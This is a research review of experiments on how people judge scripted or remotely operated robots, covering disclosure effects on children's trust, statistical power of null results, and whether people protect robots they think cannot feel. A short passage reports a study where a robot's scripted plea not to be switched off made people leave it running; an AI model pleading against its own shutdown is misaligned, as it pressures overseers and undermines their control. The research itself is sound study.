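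A scripted robot falls between the two cases that Furlough and colleagues compared. No one is operating it when the accident happens, but it does not choose what to do either. People should blame it about as little as they would a wet floor if they judge it by its lack of choice, but they might blame it almost as much as they would a human colleague if they judge it by the absence of an operator. The tool view predicts that people will blame the programmer, but Furlough's participants were not given that option.

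## What happens when people are told or shown that a robot is scripted

Neither the people who debated with Bender nor those whom Robovie denied a prize knew for certain that the robot was scripted. Several teams have given only some participants this kind of knowledge, but they disclosed different things. Some told people that the robot's lines were fixed or that a human operated it, and others described or showed how the robot worked in general.

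Most of these researchers asked how human, alive or trustworthy the robot seemed, not whether it could do wrong or be wronged, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether people attribute moral standing to it. Gary's studies of credit and unfairness are a partial exception.

### Telling children that the lines are fixed

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to simply telling people that a robot is scripted. In Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged eight and nine each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which chatted with them, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she used the interruptions to explain what robots lack. After the story, for example, she said that the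 story had already been in Nao's computer, because "robots can only say what is in their computer". The other children heard remarks of the same length on unrelated subjects, such as the dragons and wizards in fairytales.

She also demonstrated that Nao was scripted. Nao had prepared sentences about fries and pancakes, so she invited the child to answer "pizza" instead and pointed out that Nao could not respond properly. Later she turned the robot away from the child, and it carried on regardless.

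Afterwards, a second researcher interviewed the children, who answered on five-point scales:

| What the children rated | Average without the explanation | Average with the explanation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao has mental abilities, such as thinking for itself | 3.53 | 1.60 | 3.0 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.3 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.2 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
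| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.4 |
| Nao feels like a friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.2 (not statistically reliable) |

The explanation changed what the children believed about Nao far more than how it felt to be with it. Children who had just heard repeatedly that Nao could not think or feel still leaned towards agreeing that talking to it was like talking to a person. Reeves and Nass would expect this result, as would Clark and Fischer, since a child can enjoy a character's company while knowing how the puppet works. The result is harder to explain if children befriend a robot because they think it has a mind. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions.

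The largest difference in the table, on the questions about mental abilities, deserves the least weight. The experimenter had just told the children that Nao doesn't choose what it does, think for itself or feel happy or angry, and some may just have repeated what they were told. The researchers foresaw this and included a more general scale of human-likeness, on which the average also fell sharply, from 3.53 to 2.22. But two of its four items were whether Nao is like a machine and whether it is fake, which the lesson had more or less covered too. When the children placed Nao on a nine-point line between pictures of people and a machine, the explanation moved the average only from 5.0 to 6.0, still closer to the middle of the line than to the machine.

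The experimenter's explanation also combined two claims, that people had put Nao's words into it and that Nao "doesn't feel anything", has no favourite colour and doesn't care when it loses. Bender's debating partners seemed to withhold moral standing more because of its lack of feelings than because of its programming, but this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two claims. Researchers could test them separately by telling one group only about the script and another only about the missing feelings.

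Van Straten and colleagues describe earlier studies that provide indirect evidence, in which adults explained to children how a robot worked without denying that it had mental abilities. Bumby and Dautenhahn let children watch someone program a robot, and the children still attributed feelings and free will to it. Turkle and colleagues told children about a robot's technology and let them control it themselves, and the children still felt that it was a companion. Van Straten and colleagues think this is likely because children see no contradiction between a robot having a mind and people building and controlling it. If so, learning about the programming does little by itself to change children's views, but being told that the robot has no mental abilities does change them. However, the earlier studies used group discussions and open interviews, which are not well suited to detecting a partial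 change in children's views.

### Revealing a human operator

Most of the children in that experiment never noticed that a research assistant was triggering Nao's lines. In *The wizard and I* (2022), Van Straten's group went on to test what happens when children do know. The researchers had 168 children aged seven to ten each meet a Nao robot once, and either hid the remote control or made it obvious. Children who knew about the remote control saw the robot as less autonomous and less human-like. But as far as the researchers could detect, they felt just as close to it, trusted it as much, and were no less inclined to see it as alive or to feel that they were in somebody's company.

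MIT Media Lab's *making new robot friends* describes a group of children who had just learned that a person controlled a robot and had tried triggering its facial expressions themselves. One boy then asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper airplane. When the researcher asked whether he meant teaching her, he said no, the robot. His answer would make equal sense if he was treating the robot as a character, as a child might offer a biscuit to a glove puppet and not to the hand inside it, or if he had not really taken in what he had just been told.

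Adults seem to respond more strongly. Gary showed 80 adults a photograph of a hidden room and told half of them that an experimenter sat there only to monitor the recording, while the robot, Robovie, spoke, moved and made eye contact by itself. The other half read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movements and eye contact. Everyone then watched the same video, in which Robovie helps a man design a miniature rock garden by showing him pictures and encouraging him. Gary had reason to expect a difference because earlier experiments, including one by Chernyak and Gary on a robot dog presented as either autonomous or controlled, had found that people attribute more to a robot when they believe it acts by itself.

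Participants who thought Robovie was acting by itself gave it an average of 2.95 out of 6 for agency, compared with 1.38 among those who knew of an operator. They also divided the credit for ideas differently:

| Credit for ideas (0 to 6) | Robovie acts by itself | An experimenter controls Robovie |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 3.98 | 2.75 |

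The last row is the most interesting for the view that a robot is a moral tool. Participants gave the programmer more credit than Robovie in both conditions, and gave the programmer the most when Robovie was supposedly autonomous. So they did not treat credit as a fixed amount that moves from the makers to the machine as the machine becomes more independent. When Gary asked whose names should appear on an award for the design, about three-quarters of participants named either both Robovie and its programmer or neither, so many apparently regarded the two as one contributor.

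In Gary's interviews with 48 other adults, the interviewer asked whether it would be unfair to Robovie to leave its name off the award, which is closer to a moral question than credit for a rock garden. Two-thirds of those who thought Robovie acted by itself said yes, compared with one-third of those who thought an experimenter controlled it. This is the clearest case so far of a disclosure changing a judgement about how people should treat a robot, but it rests on only 24 people in each group. The result was weaker when the interviewer asked whether it would be unfair for Matt to present the ideas without mentioning Robovie. In the first group 54% said yes, and in the second 33%, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

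It is also doubtful that people who called the omission unfair meant that it would wrong anyone. Only three of the 24 people who believed Robovie was autonomous thought it could experience the unfairness, and only one of the other 24 did. Those who called the omission unfair mostly explained that Robovie had contributed. They may have been applying the rule that contributors get credit, as someone might call it unfair to a book to quote only its worst page.

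The interviewees attributed little moral agency to Robovie, and even less when they knew an operator controlled it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its ability to tell right from wrong at 1.96 if they thought it acted by itself and 0.58 if they knew of the operator. They rated a woman in Robovie's position at about 5.

### When an operator makes a robot seem more human

In some studies, people have viewed a robot more favorably when a person was controlling it. According to *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants who believed that a person was controlling a robot saw it as more human-like than those who believed it was autonomous, and were more willing to call it friendly, sensitive and caring. The researchers suggest that participants treated the robot as a kind of interface and were describing the person behind it, whom the paper calls the "indirect agent". They cite other work in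 which people judged a remotely operated search and rescue robot to be warmer and more attentive than an autonomous one.

This does not really conflict with Gary's results, because Gary's participants could credit the hidden experimenter separately from Robovie. When a questionnaire covers only the robot, people can express warmth towards the operator only through their answers about the robot. Some of the eight interviewees who said it would be unfair to a remotely controlled Robovie to leave its name off the award may also have been expressing warmth towards the operator.

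Telling people that a robot has a human operator is therefore a poor substitute for telling them it is scripted, because it gives them a person to be considerate towards. We expect that telling them about a script would reduce moral concern more, but none of these experiments compares the two.

### People who do not believe what the robot tells them

A disclosure can affect participants only if they believe it. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, had 29 adults team up with a robot to play Connect 4 against a computer. A hidden operator always controlled the robot. Before the game, the robot told 11 participants "I am being controlled by a human" and told nine that it was a fully autonomous machine. It told the remaining nine nothing.

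At the end, participants rated how much they thought humans had controlled the robot. Of the 11 who had heard the truth, only three thought it was mostly or entirely under human control, while three thought it was autonomous and five were unsure. Of the nine who had heard the lie, four believed it and four thought a human was in control. Participants seem to have relied more on their own ideas about robots, or on how this one played, than on what it said about itself.

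Nasir and colleagues found no reliable differences in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy the robot seemed, but they had so few participants, and convinced so few of them, that they would probably have missed anything but a very large difference. In the second of three rounds, participants who had heard that the robot was autonomous followed its suggestions less than those who had heard nothing. In the third, those who had heard about the operator followed its suggestions less than those who had heard nothing. Both differences were borderline (p = .05), and there was no reliable difference over the game as a whole. After the game, the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, and those who had heard that it was autonomous gave fuller answers than those who had heard about the operator. This makes sense, because people have little reason to prove to another human that they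 are human, but these are a few positive results among many comparisons.

When people learn how a robot is controlled might also matter. Nasir and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tozadore and colleagues in which children met a robot and learned only afterwards that a person had been controlling it. The children then lowered their ratings of its intelligence. Children who change a rating right after such news may be responding to the news itself, or to what they think the researcher now wants to hear.

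### Describing a robot as more or less of a machine

A weaker kind of disclosure presents the robot as more of a machine without mentioning a script or an operator. For *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter and colleagues wrote two descriptions of a Nao robot that gave the same facts, but one made it sound as if it had more of a mind. Online, 78 people each read one of the descriptions beside a photograph. Those who read the one suggesting more of a mind rated Nao's mental capacities at 2.79 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the others, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

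The researchers then had 99 people, mostly students, read one of the descriptions and play a puzzle game, the Tower of Hanoi, with a real Nao. The robot had no operator, and it watched the game through its camera, worked out the best moves and told the participant which disks to move. After the game, the descriptions no longer made a reliable difference to how much mind people perceived in the robot (2.50 and 2.31), and their moral concern for it was nearly the same (5.13 and 5.12).

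It is unclear whether meeting a robot overrides what people have read about it. Wallkötter and colleagues favour the more cautious view that a paragraph of text carries less weight in person because a live robot offers so many other cues. But when they tested whether the effect was smaller in person than online, the difference was not significant either (p = .069). They suggest that settling the matter might take more than 200 people. The online and laboratory participants also came from different populations, and the laboratory session lasted five times as long.

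Children may react to such descriptions in ways they do not report. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2016), Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to young children as either a social agent or a machine before a ten-minute game. According to van Straten and colleagues, the two groups did not differ in what they said about the robot's mental abilities. Kory Westlund and colleagues did find subtle differences in where the children looked, and more parents in the social group said their child had been less shy and more talkative with the robot. Gaze alone is hard to interpret, since a child might look longer at a robot because it seems like a friend or because it is a puzzling machine.

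### Showing people how a robot decides

In *What Does the Robot Think?*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) found that a robot seemed more like a thinking being when people were shown its decisions as it made them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing how a robot works made it seem less like one. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that roams a pen looking for humans. It has six "drives", ranked by priority, including ones for sleeping to save its battery, protecting its motors and detecting a human. Its sensor readings determine which drive controls it at any moment.

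In the experiment, 22 people watched a five-minute video of R5. Another 23 watched the same video beside a diagram of the robot's six drives, each of which lit up when it became active. The researchers then asked both groups what the robot was doing and why, and scored the answers for accuracy.

| | Video only | Video with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
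| Said that the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |
| Intelligence of the robot (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 |

People who saw the diagram understood R5 much better than those who didn't, and nearly twice as many of them said it was thinking. *What's that robot thinking?*, Wortham's article for a general audience, describes them as "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking. But participants answered only yes or no, so the result shows how many people said yes, not how confident they were.

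Wortham and colleagues had expected the diagram to reduce such language. They think most people assume that finding your way around a room is easy, and were surprised by how many different things R5 had to do. That is plausible, but the diagram's wording may also have suggested that R5 was thinking. It labelled the robot's states with phrases such as "Detect Human" and "Protect Motors", which sound like the aims of somebody who wants things, much as the screen beside Bender described it as "thinking". A person who sees a machine select one of six priorities might also reasonably call that thinking without supposing that the machine has any inner life. The flat intelligence ratings are consistent with this interpretation.

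People overestimated R5 both with and without the diagram. Several who had not seen it were sure that R5 wanted to throw something into a bucket that happened to be in the pen. Those who had seen it understood R5 better, but some still credited it with far too much, such as making a three-dimensional map of the area.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. Its p-value was .050, so a single different answer could have changed whether it was statistically significant. *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017) reports both that experiment and a repeat with 55 adults who watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. The diagram again improved people's understanding substantially, but this time it did not reliably increase the share who thought R5 was thinking. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had a robot announce its decisions aloud, which improved understanding about as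 much as the diagram had. So we can be fairly confident that such displays help people understand a robot, but much less confident that they make people more likely to believe it is thinking.

Even if the reversal is real, it should not extend to a scripted robot. R5 responds to what its sensors detect, so a truthful display of its workings shows observers a selection process they had not noticed and gives them a new reason to say that it thinks. A truthful display of Bender's workings would give them less reason to say so, because they would see an operator clicking through a list of sentences.

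### How much a null result can show

In several of these experiments, disclosure made no detectable difference to at least one outcome, such as closeness, trust or moral concern. Whether this is good evidence that disclosure has no effect depends largely on how many people took part.

A study that compares two groups of *n* people each, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so the smallest difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. This is 0.43 standard deviations with 84 people per group and 0.67 with 35.

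| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| *The wizard and I*, hidden or obvious operator | about 84 | 0.43 |
| van Straten and colleagues, with or without explanation | 72 | 0.47 |
| *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, in person | about 50 | 0.56 |
| Bender, with or without the screen | about 35 | 0.67 |
| Nasir and colleagues, controlled or autonomous | 9 and 11 | about 1.3 |

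As a rule of thumb, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Every experiment in the table would therefore usually miss a small effect, and the last would usually miss even a large one.

Some of the null results are still informative. In the first Dutch experiment, the experimenter's thorough explanation of what robots lack lowered children's trust by 0.6 standard deviations. With groups of 84, *The wizard and I* had about a 96% chance of detecting an equally large drop from revealing the operator. From its null result, we can conclude that learning about an operator damages children's trust less than the explanation did. But the explanation reduced the feeling of being with a person by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and *The wizard and I* had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so we can learn little from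 its null result on that measure.

The null result for closeness doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. The average fell by 0.14 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.10. A fall of 0.38 would be about half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the observed drop in trust. Van Straten and colleagues infer that children's feelings of friendship are independent of how they perceive the robot, but these figures don't support so strong a conclusion. When the group later tested 276 children in *Transparent robots* (2023), closeness did fall. The robot gave the explanation itself in that experiment, which might account for the different result, but the larger sample was also more likely to reveal a modest effect that was already present in the earlier study.

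Moral concern is even harder to study this way, because disclosure probably affects it indirectly, through perceived mind. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, perceived mind and moral concern correlated at about 0.4. Even if this correlation exists entirely because seeing a mind causes moral concern, and the descriptions had changed perceived mind as much in person as they did online (0.76 standard deviations), moral concern would have changed by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting that change would take more than 160 people per group, and the experiment had about 50. The nearly identical averages for moral concern are evidence against a large effect, but they would also be common if there were a small one.

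Another problem, besides sample size, is that nearly all adults already know that robots run on programs, so telling one group this may give it no information that the other group lacks. In that case, a null result would show that the announcement was redundant, not that the knowledge makes no difference. Researchers can partly guard against this by asking all participants where they think the robot's words come from, as Nasir and colleagues did, and by disclosing something less obvious, such as Bender's readiness to argue either side.

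### Robots that run on language models

A growing number of robots and chatbots use a language model, which composes each reply from the conversation so far, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. Calling these systems "only programmed" is as accurate as saying it of Bender, but much less informative. Programmers chose Bender's exact words, but nobody decides in advance which sentences a language model will produce. Its developers choose its training and usually give it general instructions.

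In the pizza demonstration, Nao could not handle "pizza" because it had sentences only about fries and pancakes, and any child could see that its side of the conversation was fixed. A robot with a language model, by contrast, could probably talk about pizza. There is no comparable way to show people that such a robot is not really following the conversation, because it does follow it in the sense that what a person says affects what the robot says next.

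Arguing with a language model is less odd than arguing with a recording, because an objection that leaves Bender's next line unchanged might lead the model to produce a concession or a better argument. People who argue with a language model may therefore be trying to get a different answer, whatever they think about its moral standing. Blame is also harder to trace, because a reply may surprise the developers as much as the user, as with the unpredictable robots that Franklin and colleagues had in mind.

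In *Transparent robots*, children aged eight to ten met a robot that told them it was a machine and lacked human mental capacities. They felt less close to it and trusted it less than children whose robot said nothing of the kind, apparently in part because they saw it as less human-like. Of these experiments, this is the closest comparison to language models, many of which will describe themselves as programs without feelings.

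Such a disclaimer is somewhat paradoxical, however, because a robot that explains its own limits seems to know about itself. In their first experiment, van Straten and colleagues therefore had a person explain what Nao lacked. With a scripted robot, the paradox disappears once people learn that someone wrote the disclaimer, but it is harder to dispel with a language model. The model may produce the disclaimer because its developers trained it to, but it can also answer follow-up questions about it, and a fluent discussion of why it has no mind could make some users wonder whether it has one.

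The result with Wortham's diagram suggests a similar risk for language models. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can show these to users as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. If a diagram with six labels made more people say that a tracked vehicle was thinking, a page of apparent first-person deliberation could well have a larger effect. Experiments on scripted robots cannot test this, because those robots have no deliberation to display.

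## Whether people protect robots they believe cannot feel

A parent might stop a child from kicking a robot vacuum cleaner because they think the child is hurting it, because they don't want to pay for a new one, because they worry that the child is learning to be cruel, or because they find the scene unpleasant to watch. Someone who is quite sure that the vacuum cleaner feels nothing could still have any of the last three reasons.

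People can therefore protect a robot without attributing moral patiency to it. They attribute patiency if they think the mistreatment wrongs the robot itself, for example by making it suffer. But they may instead object because the robot is someone's property and the owner is wronged, or because they are concerned about the abuser's character and the people or animals the abuser might hurt next. They may also step in because the scene upsets them, although that gives them an equally good reason to look away.

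People clearly treat the robot as a moral patient only when they believe it would suffer. They may also do so when they believe it can be wronged without suffering. We can wrong people this way, for example by breaking a promise to someone who never finds out, but it is much harder to tell when somebody believes this about a robot.

### Bargaining with machines described as having feelings

Two studies in Lee's dissertation tested whether people grant a machine more moral standing if they are told that it can feel. In the first, 202 people divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and a machine. They played a dictator game, in which the machine had to accept whatever they gave it, and then an ultimatum game, in which it could reject their offer and leave both sides with nothing. Lee told each participant that the machine could feel, reason, do both or do neither.

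In the second study, 226 people in the United States had up to six minutes to negotiate with a virtual robot over clocks, records, paintings and lamps. Every robot opened with the same lopsided offer and followed the same strategy. Lee again varied how the robots were described, and also varied their lines. The robot described as unable to feel or reason said things like "Does not compute", while the one described as able only to feel said "Yay! I'm happy."

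Participants rated the machine's moral standing after they had finished bargaining:

| Study | Cannot feel | Can feel | Cannot reason | Can reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum games | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| Negotiation | 3.08 | 4.03 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

A robot's apparent ability to feel made a difference in both studies, by a little over half a standard deviation in the negotiation. Its apparent ability to reason made a reliable difference only in the first study. Lee suggests that moral standing may depend more on feeling as an exchange becomes more complex. The pattern could also arise because the negotiating robots kept expressing their feelings, whereas participants in the first study only read about them. Moreover, finding a significant effect of reasoning in only one study is weak evidence that the effect really differed between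 the two.

Participants still gave some moral standing to the robots that supposedly could not feel. Part of this may be concern for property, because one of Lee's questions about moral standing was about stealing from the robot. But in the dictator game, participants also gave an average of about four of their 20 tickets to a machine that could neither feel nor reason, although it had no use for a lottery prize and could not retaliate. They gave about eight to a machine that could feel but not reason. If the machine could reason, adding feelings made no reliable difference to what they gave. Participants may have given some of the tickets out of a habit of sharing, or to look fair to the researchers.

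When the bargaining was competitive, granting a robot more moral standing did not make people let it win more points. The highest scorer would receive $10. Participants did send more happy faces to a robot with feelings, and more often told it that both sides should be happy with the agreement. We would expect this from people who are playing along with a character and are kind to it as long as they lose nothing by it, but people also drive hard bargains with other humans, whom they certainly regard as moral patients.

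### Whether seeing a robot as an agent makes it seem less of a patient

Gray and Wegner proposed in 2009 that people tend to see each party to a moral act as either the one who acts or the one who is acted upon. If this tendency, called moral typecasting, applies to robots, people should feel less protective of a robot that seems capable of doing wrong.

Lee's participants did not fully separate feeling from thinking. Hearing that the negotiating robot could feel raised their ratings of its agency (thinking and planning) from 2.77 to 4.14. Hearing that it could reason raised them slightly less, from 2.89 to 4.01. This does not refute moral typecasting, which is about roles in a moral act rather than mental capacities in general. But in an online experiment that asked about moral roles after humans treated a robot well or badly, people who saw the robot as more of a moral agent also saw it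 as more of a moral patient.

Lee's agency ratings also indicate that the negotiating robot's supposed feelings probably raised its moral standing. If seeing more agency in the robot had been enough, telling participants that it could reason should have raised its standing too, but this made no reliable difference.

### Children who saw someone hit a robot

Lee's participants were only told whether a machine could feel. In *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) let children see a robot's limits for themselves. Momo, a toy robot about a foot tall with a phone for a face, recited stored answers and had no hidden operator. Sixty children, half aged eight or nine and half aged 14 or 15, each talked to it for about eight minutes. When a child asked something it had no answer for, it stayed silent or said something irrelevant, and Shen made sure every child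 saw this happen. Another 60 children talked to the same program on a phone without the robot's body.

An accomplice of Shen's then came in and asked Momo how it was. After five wrong answers, the accomplice said "This is frustrating!" and hit Momo on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

Shen asked the children whether hitting Momo was all right, why, and whether it would be all right in a country where people usually hit such robots. Children counted as recognising a moral obligation to Momo only if they objected in both cases and gave a reason for Momo's own sake. An owner's disappointment did not count. The children also answered the same questions about a person, a pet and a basic phone. The figures for the pet and the basic phone below come from the children who met the robot:

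| What the person hits | Ages 8–9: not all right | Ages 8–9: obligation for its own sake | Ages 14–15: not all right | Ages 14–15: obligation for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo the robot | 100% | 93% | 90% | 43% |
| Momo on a phone screen | 100% | 47% | 57% | 17% |
| A basic phone | 70% | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| A pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Asking only whether it is wrong to hit something can be misleading. Many children objected to hitting the basic phone, but hardly any thought they owed it anything. Similarly, 27 of the 30 teenagers who met the robot, Momo, said that hitting it was not all right, but only 13 satisfied Shen's full test for regarding it as a moral patient. Asking only the first question would have made that number seem about twice as large.

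Most of the younger children who met the test appealed to Momo's feelings, while seven of the 13 teenagers appealed to feelings they knew were artificial. One 14-year-old argued that if code makes a robot sad then it is still sad, "even if it's being like controlled or forced to react that way". Another was unsure whether Momo had real feelings but thought its reaction made it seem so. These teenagers thought programming was how a robot came to have feelings, or at least something close enough to feelings to matter.

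This supports the idea that people withhold moral standing from a robot because it seems to lack feelings rather than because it is programmed. After reading the children's answers, Shen expanded the list of moral reasons to include claims that Momo had emotions, whether ordinary or artificial. If these claims are not counted, the share of younger children recognising an obligation to the robot falls from 93% to 77%, and the share of teenagers falls from 43% to 30%, which is still a substantial minority.

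Five of the 13 teenagers appealed to fairness, and one child argued that hitting Momo was unfair because it had trouble hearing. They may have thought that someone can wrong a robot without hurting it. But children could give several reasons, so some who mentioned fairness may also have believed that Momo had feelings. It is also hard to know how literally they meant it, as with the adults who thought it unfair to leave Robovie's name off an award.

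Momo ran the same program in a robot body and on a phone, but the body made a big difference to how children responded. Among the younger children who recognised an obligation to the robot, 36% mentioned physical harm, while none did for the phone version. How people regard a machine therefore depends on more than what its program does.

### Whether harming or helping a robot makes people see feelings in it

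People may sometimes decide whether to protect a robot before they decide whether it can feel. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) describes experiments by Ward and colleagues in which people thought a robot was more capable of feeling pain if someone harmed it than if someone treated it properly. Psychologists call this the "harm-made mind". Ward and colleagues suggest that people expect a wrong to have a victim, so when they see something that looks like cruelty, they assume that its target suffers.

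If this is right, asking people whether a robot can feel pain just after they have watched someone hit it does not show what they believed beforehand. Shen interviewed the children only minutes after the accomplice hit Momo, so they may have attributed some feelings to the robot because they had just seen it hit.

Tanibe and colleagues tested whether kindness has a similar effect. They asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. In half the stories, either the participant or the relative repaired it. In the other half, one of them only moved it to the next room.

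Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away. None of these differences appeared when the relative did the repair. The relative's repair fixed the robot just as well, so the differences probably didn't arise simply because participants thought a working robot could feel more than a broken one.

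However, imagining the repair did not make people more reluctant to hit the robot with a bat, although we might expect it to if they thought the robot had more feelings. Perhaps nearly everyone was already reluctant to hit it. Another explanation is that people dislike throwing away something they have taken the trouble to fix. Tanibe and colleagues' statistical analysis fits their view that seeing pleasure in the robot led people to protect it. But they measured perceived pleasure and protectiveness at about the same time, so people might equally have become fond of the robot first and then attributed more of a mind to it.

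### Adults who watch people abuse robots

American adults rate every current AI system below an ant for moral patiency, but many get upset when they see somebody kick a robot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 adults one of three 35-second videos. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kicked or shoved a two-legged robot or a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Participants reported how angry and guilty they felt and answered open questions about whether the treatment was acceptable.

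| Average rating | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |

The differences in anger between the spider-like robot and the other two are fairly large, at more than half a standard deviation. For guilt, only the difference between the spider-like and two-legged robots is statistically reliable.

Yang and colleagues conclude that people become more protective as robots become more human-like, but the videos do not establish this because the abuse also differed between robots. The people in the videos of the two-legged and humanoid robots seemed to be bullying them. Someone pulling the legs off a mechanical spider could be testing it, as several participants assumed. The paper also describes the third robot inconsistently, as humanoid in the method but as "animal-like" and "four-legged" in the account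 of what participants wrote. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to analyse the same 201 people and identify this robot as the Unitree G1, a humanoid.

Anger cannot tell us why people objected, because someone might be angry about suffering, waste or bullying. The written answers are more useful, and the two papers together include examples of all four reasons for protecting a robot:

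| Reason | What a participant wrote | Who is wronged or affected |
|---|---|---|
| It would suffer | "totally wrong and akin to torturing an animal" | The robot |
| It is property | "wasteful and disrespectful to destroy property" | The owner |
| Cruelty reflects on the person | "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" | The person and possible future victims |
| The scene is upsetting | "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain" | The onlooker |

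Even the comparison with torturing an animal is not conclusive, since the person who made it may have meant that the two acts look alike or show the same cruelty. The participant who felt hurt had just called the treatment morally acceptable, so people can be upset by a scene without condemning it. Others who watched the spider-like robot called their own sympathy "irrational".

Many participants who saw the two-legged or humanoid robot were concerned about the abusers' character. Yang and colleagues grouped participants by whether they gave relatively more weight to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and purity. People in both groups criticised the abusers' character, and some added that the robot had no feelings. People could therefore condemn the abuse strongly without thinking that it wronged the robot. These videos cannot show whether people who abuse robots are more likely to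 abuse humans.

Many participants also seemed to treat feeling as a condition for protecting robots for their own sake. One wrote, "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws", which implies that the robot in the video did not yet qualify. Among participants who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity and who saw one of the two more human-like robots, roughly 40% supported some legal protection. But laws also protect works of art and historic buildings, so supporting a law does not show that someone believes robots can suffer.

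### Stories about wronging a robot

People can describe in some detail how someone might wrong a robot, and much of what they describe does not involve pain. Each story that Banks collected in 2021 was about one of three robots, all called Ray, which the participant had just seen in a video. In stories about harm, physical attacks were the most common theme, with 131 mentions, followed by insults and other verbal attacks (54) and treating Ray as an object (51). One character sold Ray's parts for scrap. In stories about betrayal, people exploited Ray, deceived it or abandoned it. In a story about unfairness, a restaurant hostess greeted a party of four that included Ray and asked whether they meant three.

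If the hostess wrongs Ray, she does so by refusing to count it as somebody, since she does not hurt it or damage anyone's property. These stories suggest that people can at least imagine wronging a robot in ways that do not depend on suffering, though the story's author may well have imagined that Ray's feelings were hurt.

We cannot tell from the stories how many people believe that such wrongs are possible, partly because Banks left out responses that completely rejected the premise. A participant who wrote that nobody can betray a machine would have clearly answered our question, but would have been excluded from the results.

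Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, reanalysed these stories, now counted as 1,395 by 465 people, to see whether the robot's shape mattered. Across 36 themes, participants treated the human-like, spider-like and machine-like versions of Ray as moral patients about equally often, with two exceptions, both about liberty. People were most likely to give way to the spider-like robot, perhaps to keep their distance from it, and most likely to write about designing robots to be free when Ray looked human.

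The anger ratings, by contrast, differed a lot between the robots in the videos. A robot's appearance, or what happens to it, may affect how upsetting its mistreatment is to watch more than it affects whether people can conceive of wronging it. But this is only a guess, because the tasks were so different.

### Robots that object to being switched off

Some of the clearest effects on behaviour come from robots that seem to mind what happens to them. Banks describes work by Connolly and colleagues (2020) in which people were more likely to intervene against the abuse of a robot when other robots nearby expressed sadness about it. In an experiment by Darling and colleagues (2015), people hesitated more before striking a robot if they had heard a story about its past, though this may be true only of highly empathetic people. Kahn and colleagues (2015) found that people were more likely to give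 away a robot's secret if its social behaviour was rudimentary. Unlike striking a robot, telling its secret would not damage it or create an upsetting scene.

Horstmann and colleagues (2018) let participants choose whether to switch off a robot they had just interacted with. Participants were more inclined to leave the robot on if it made a scripted plea not to be switched off.

Participants may have been reluctant to switch the robot off because they thought it was afraid, which would mean they attributed moral patiency to it. But they may also have treated its objection as a request, and people often comply with requests without thinking about who made them. A note on a computer that says "please do not switch off" can have the same effect, even though nobody thinks the computer would mind. Participants may also have worried that switching the robot off would damage it, or have found the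 pleading unpleasant and wanted it to stop, much like the people who apologised to a robotic cat. A study could compare this robot with one that asks in a flat voice to stay on because an update is still running. If people were just as reluctant to switch off the second robot, the first robot's apparent fear would not explain their reluctance.

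## Whether consciousness can be faked and morality cannot

The studies so far concern what people attribute to robots. Lee's suggestion that consciousness can be faked, but morality is less likely to be, also raises the question of what people ought to attribute to them. Participant 30's remark about Bender is weak evidence that people think this way, but the suggestion could still be right as a philosophical claim.

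To fake something is to give a convincing appearance of it without having it. A forger can fake a Vermeer because a painting can look like a Vermeer without being one. Something might be impossible to fake because nobody can produce a convincing appearance of it, or because anything with that appearance is the real thing. A loud noise is impossible to fake for the second reason, since a noise that sounds loud to everyone in the room is loud.

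Lee does not say why morality would be hard to fake. The claim could mean that a moral argument is equally good or bad no matter who makes it, that people can tell when a robot lacks moral feeling, or that moral standing depends only on performance.

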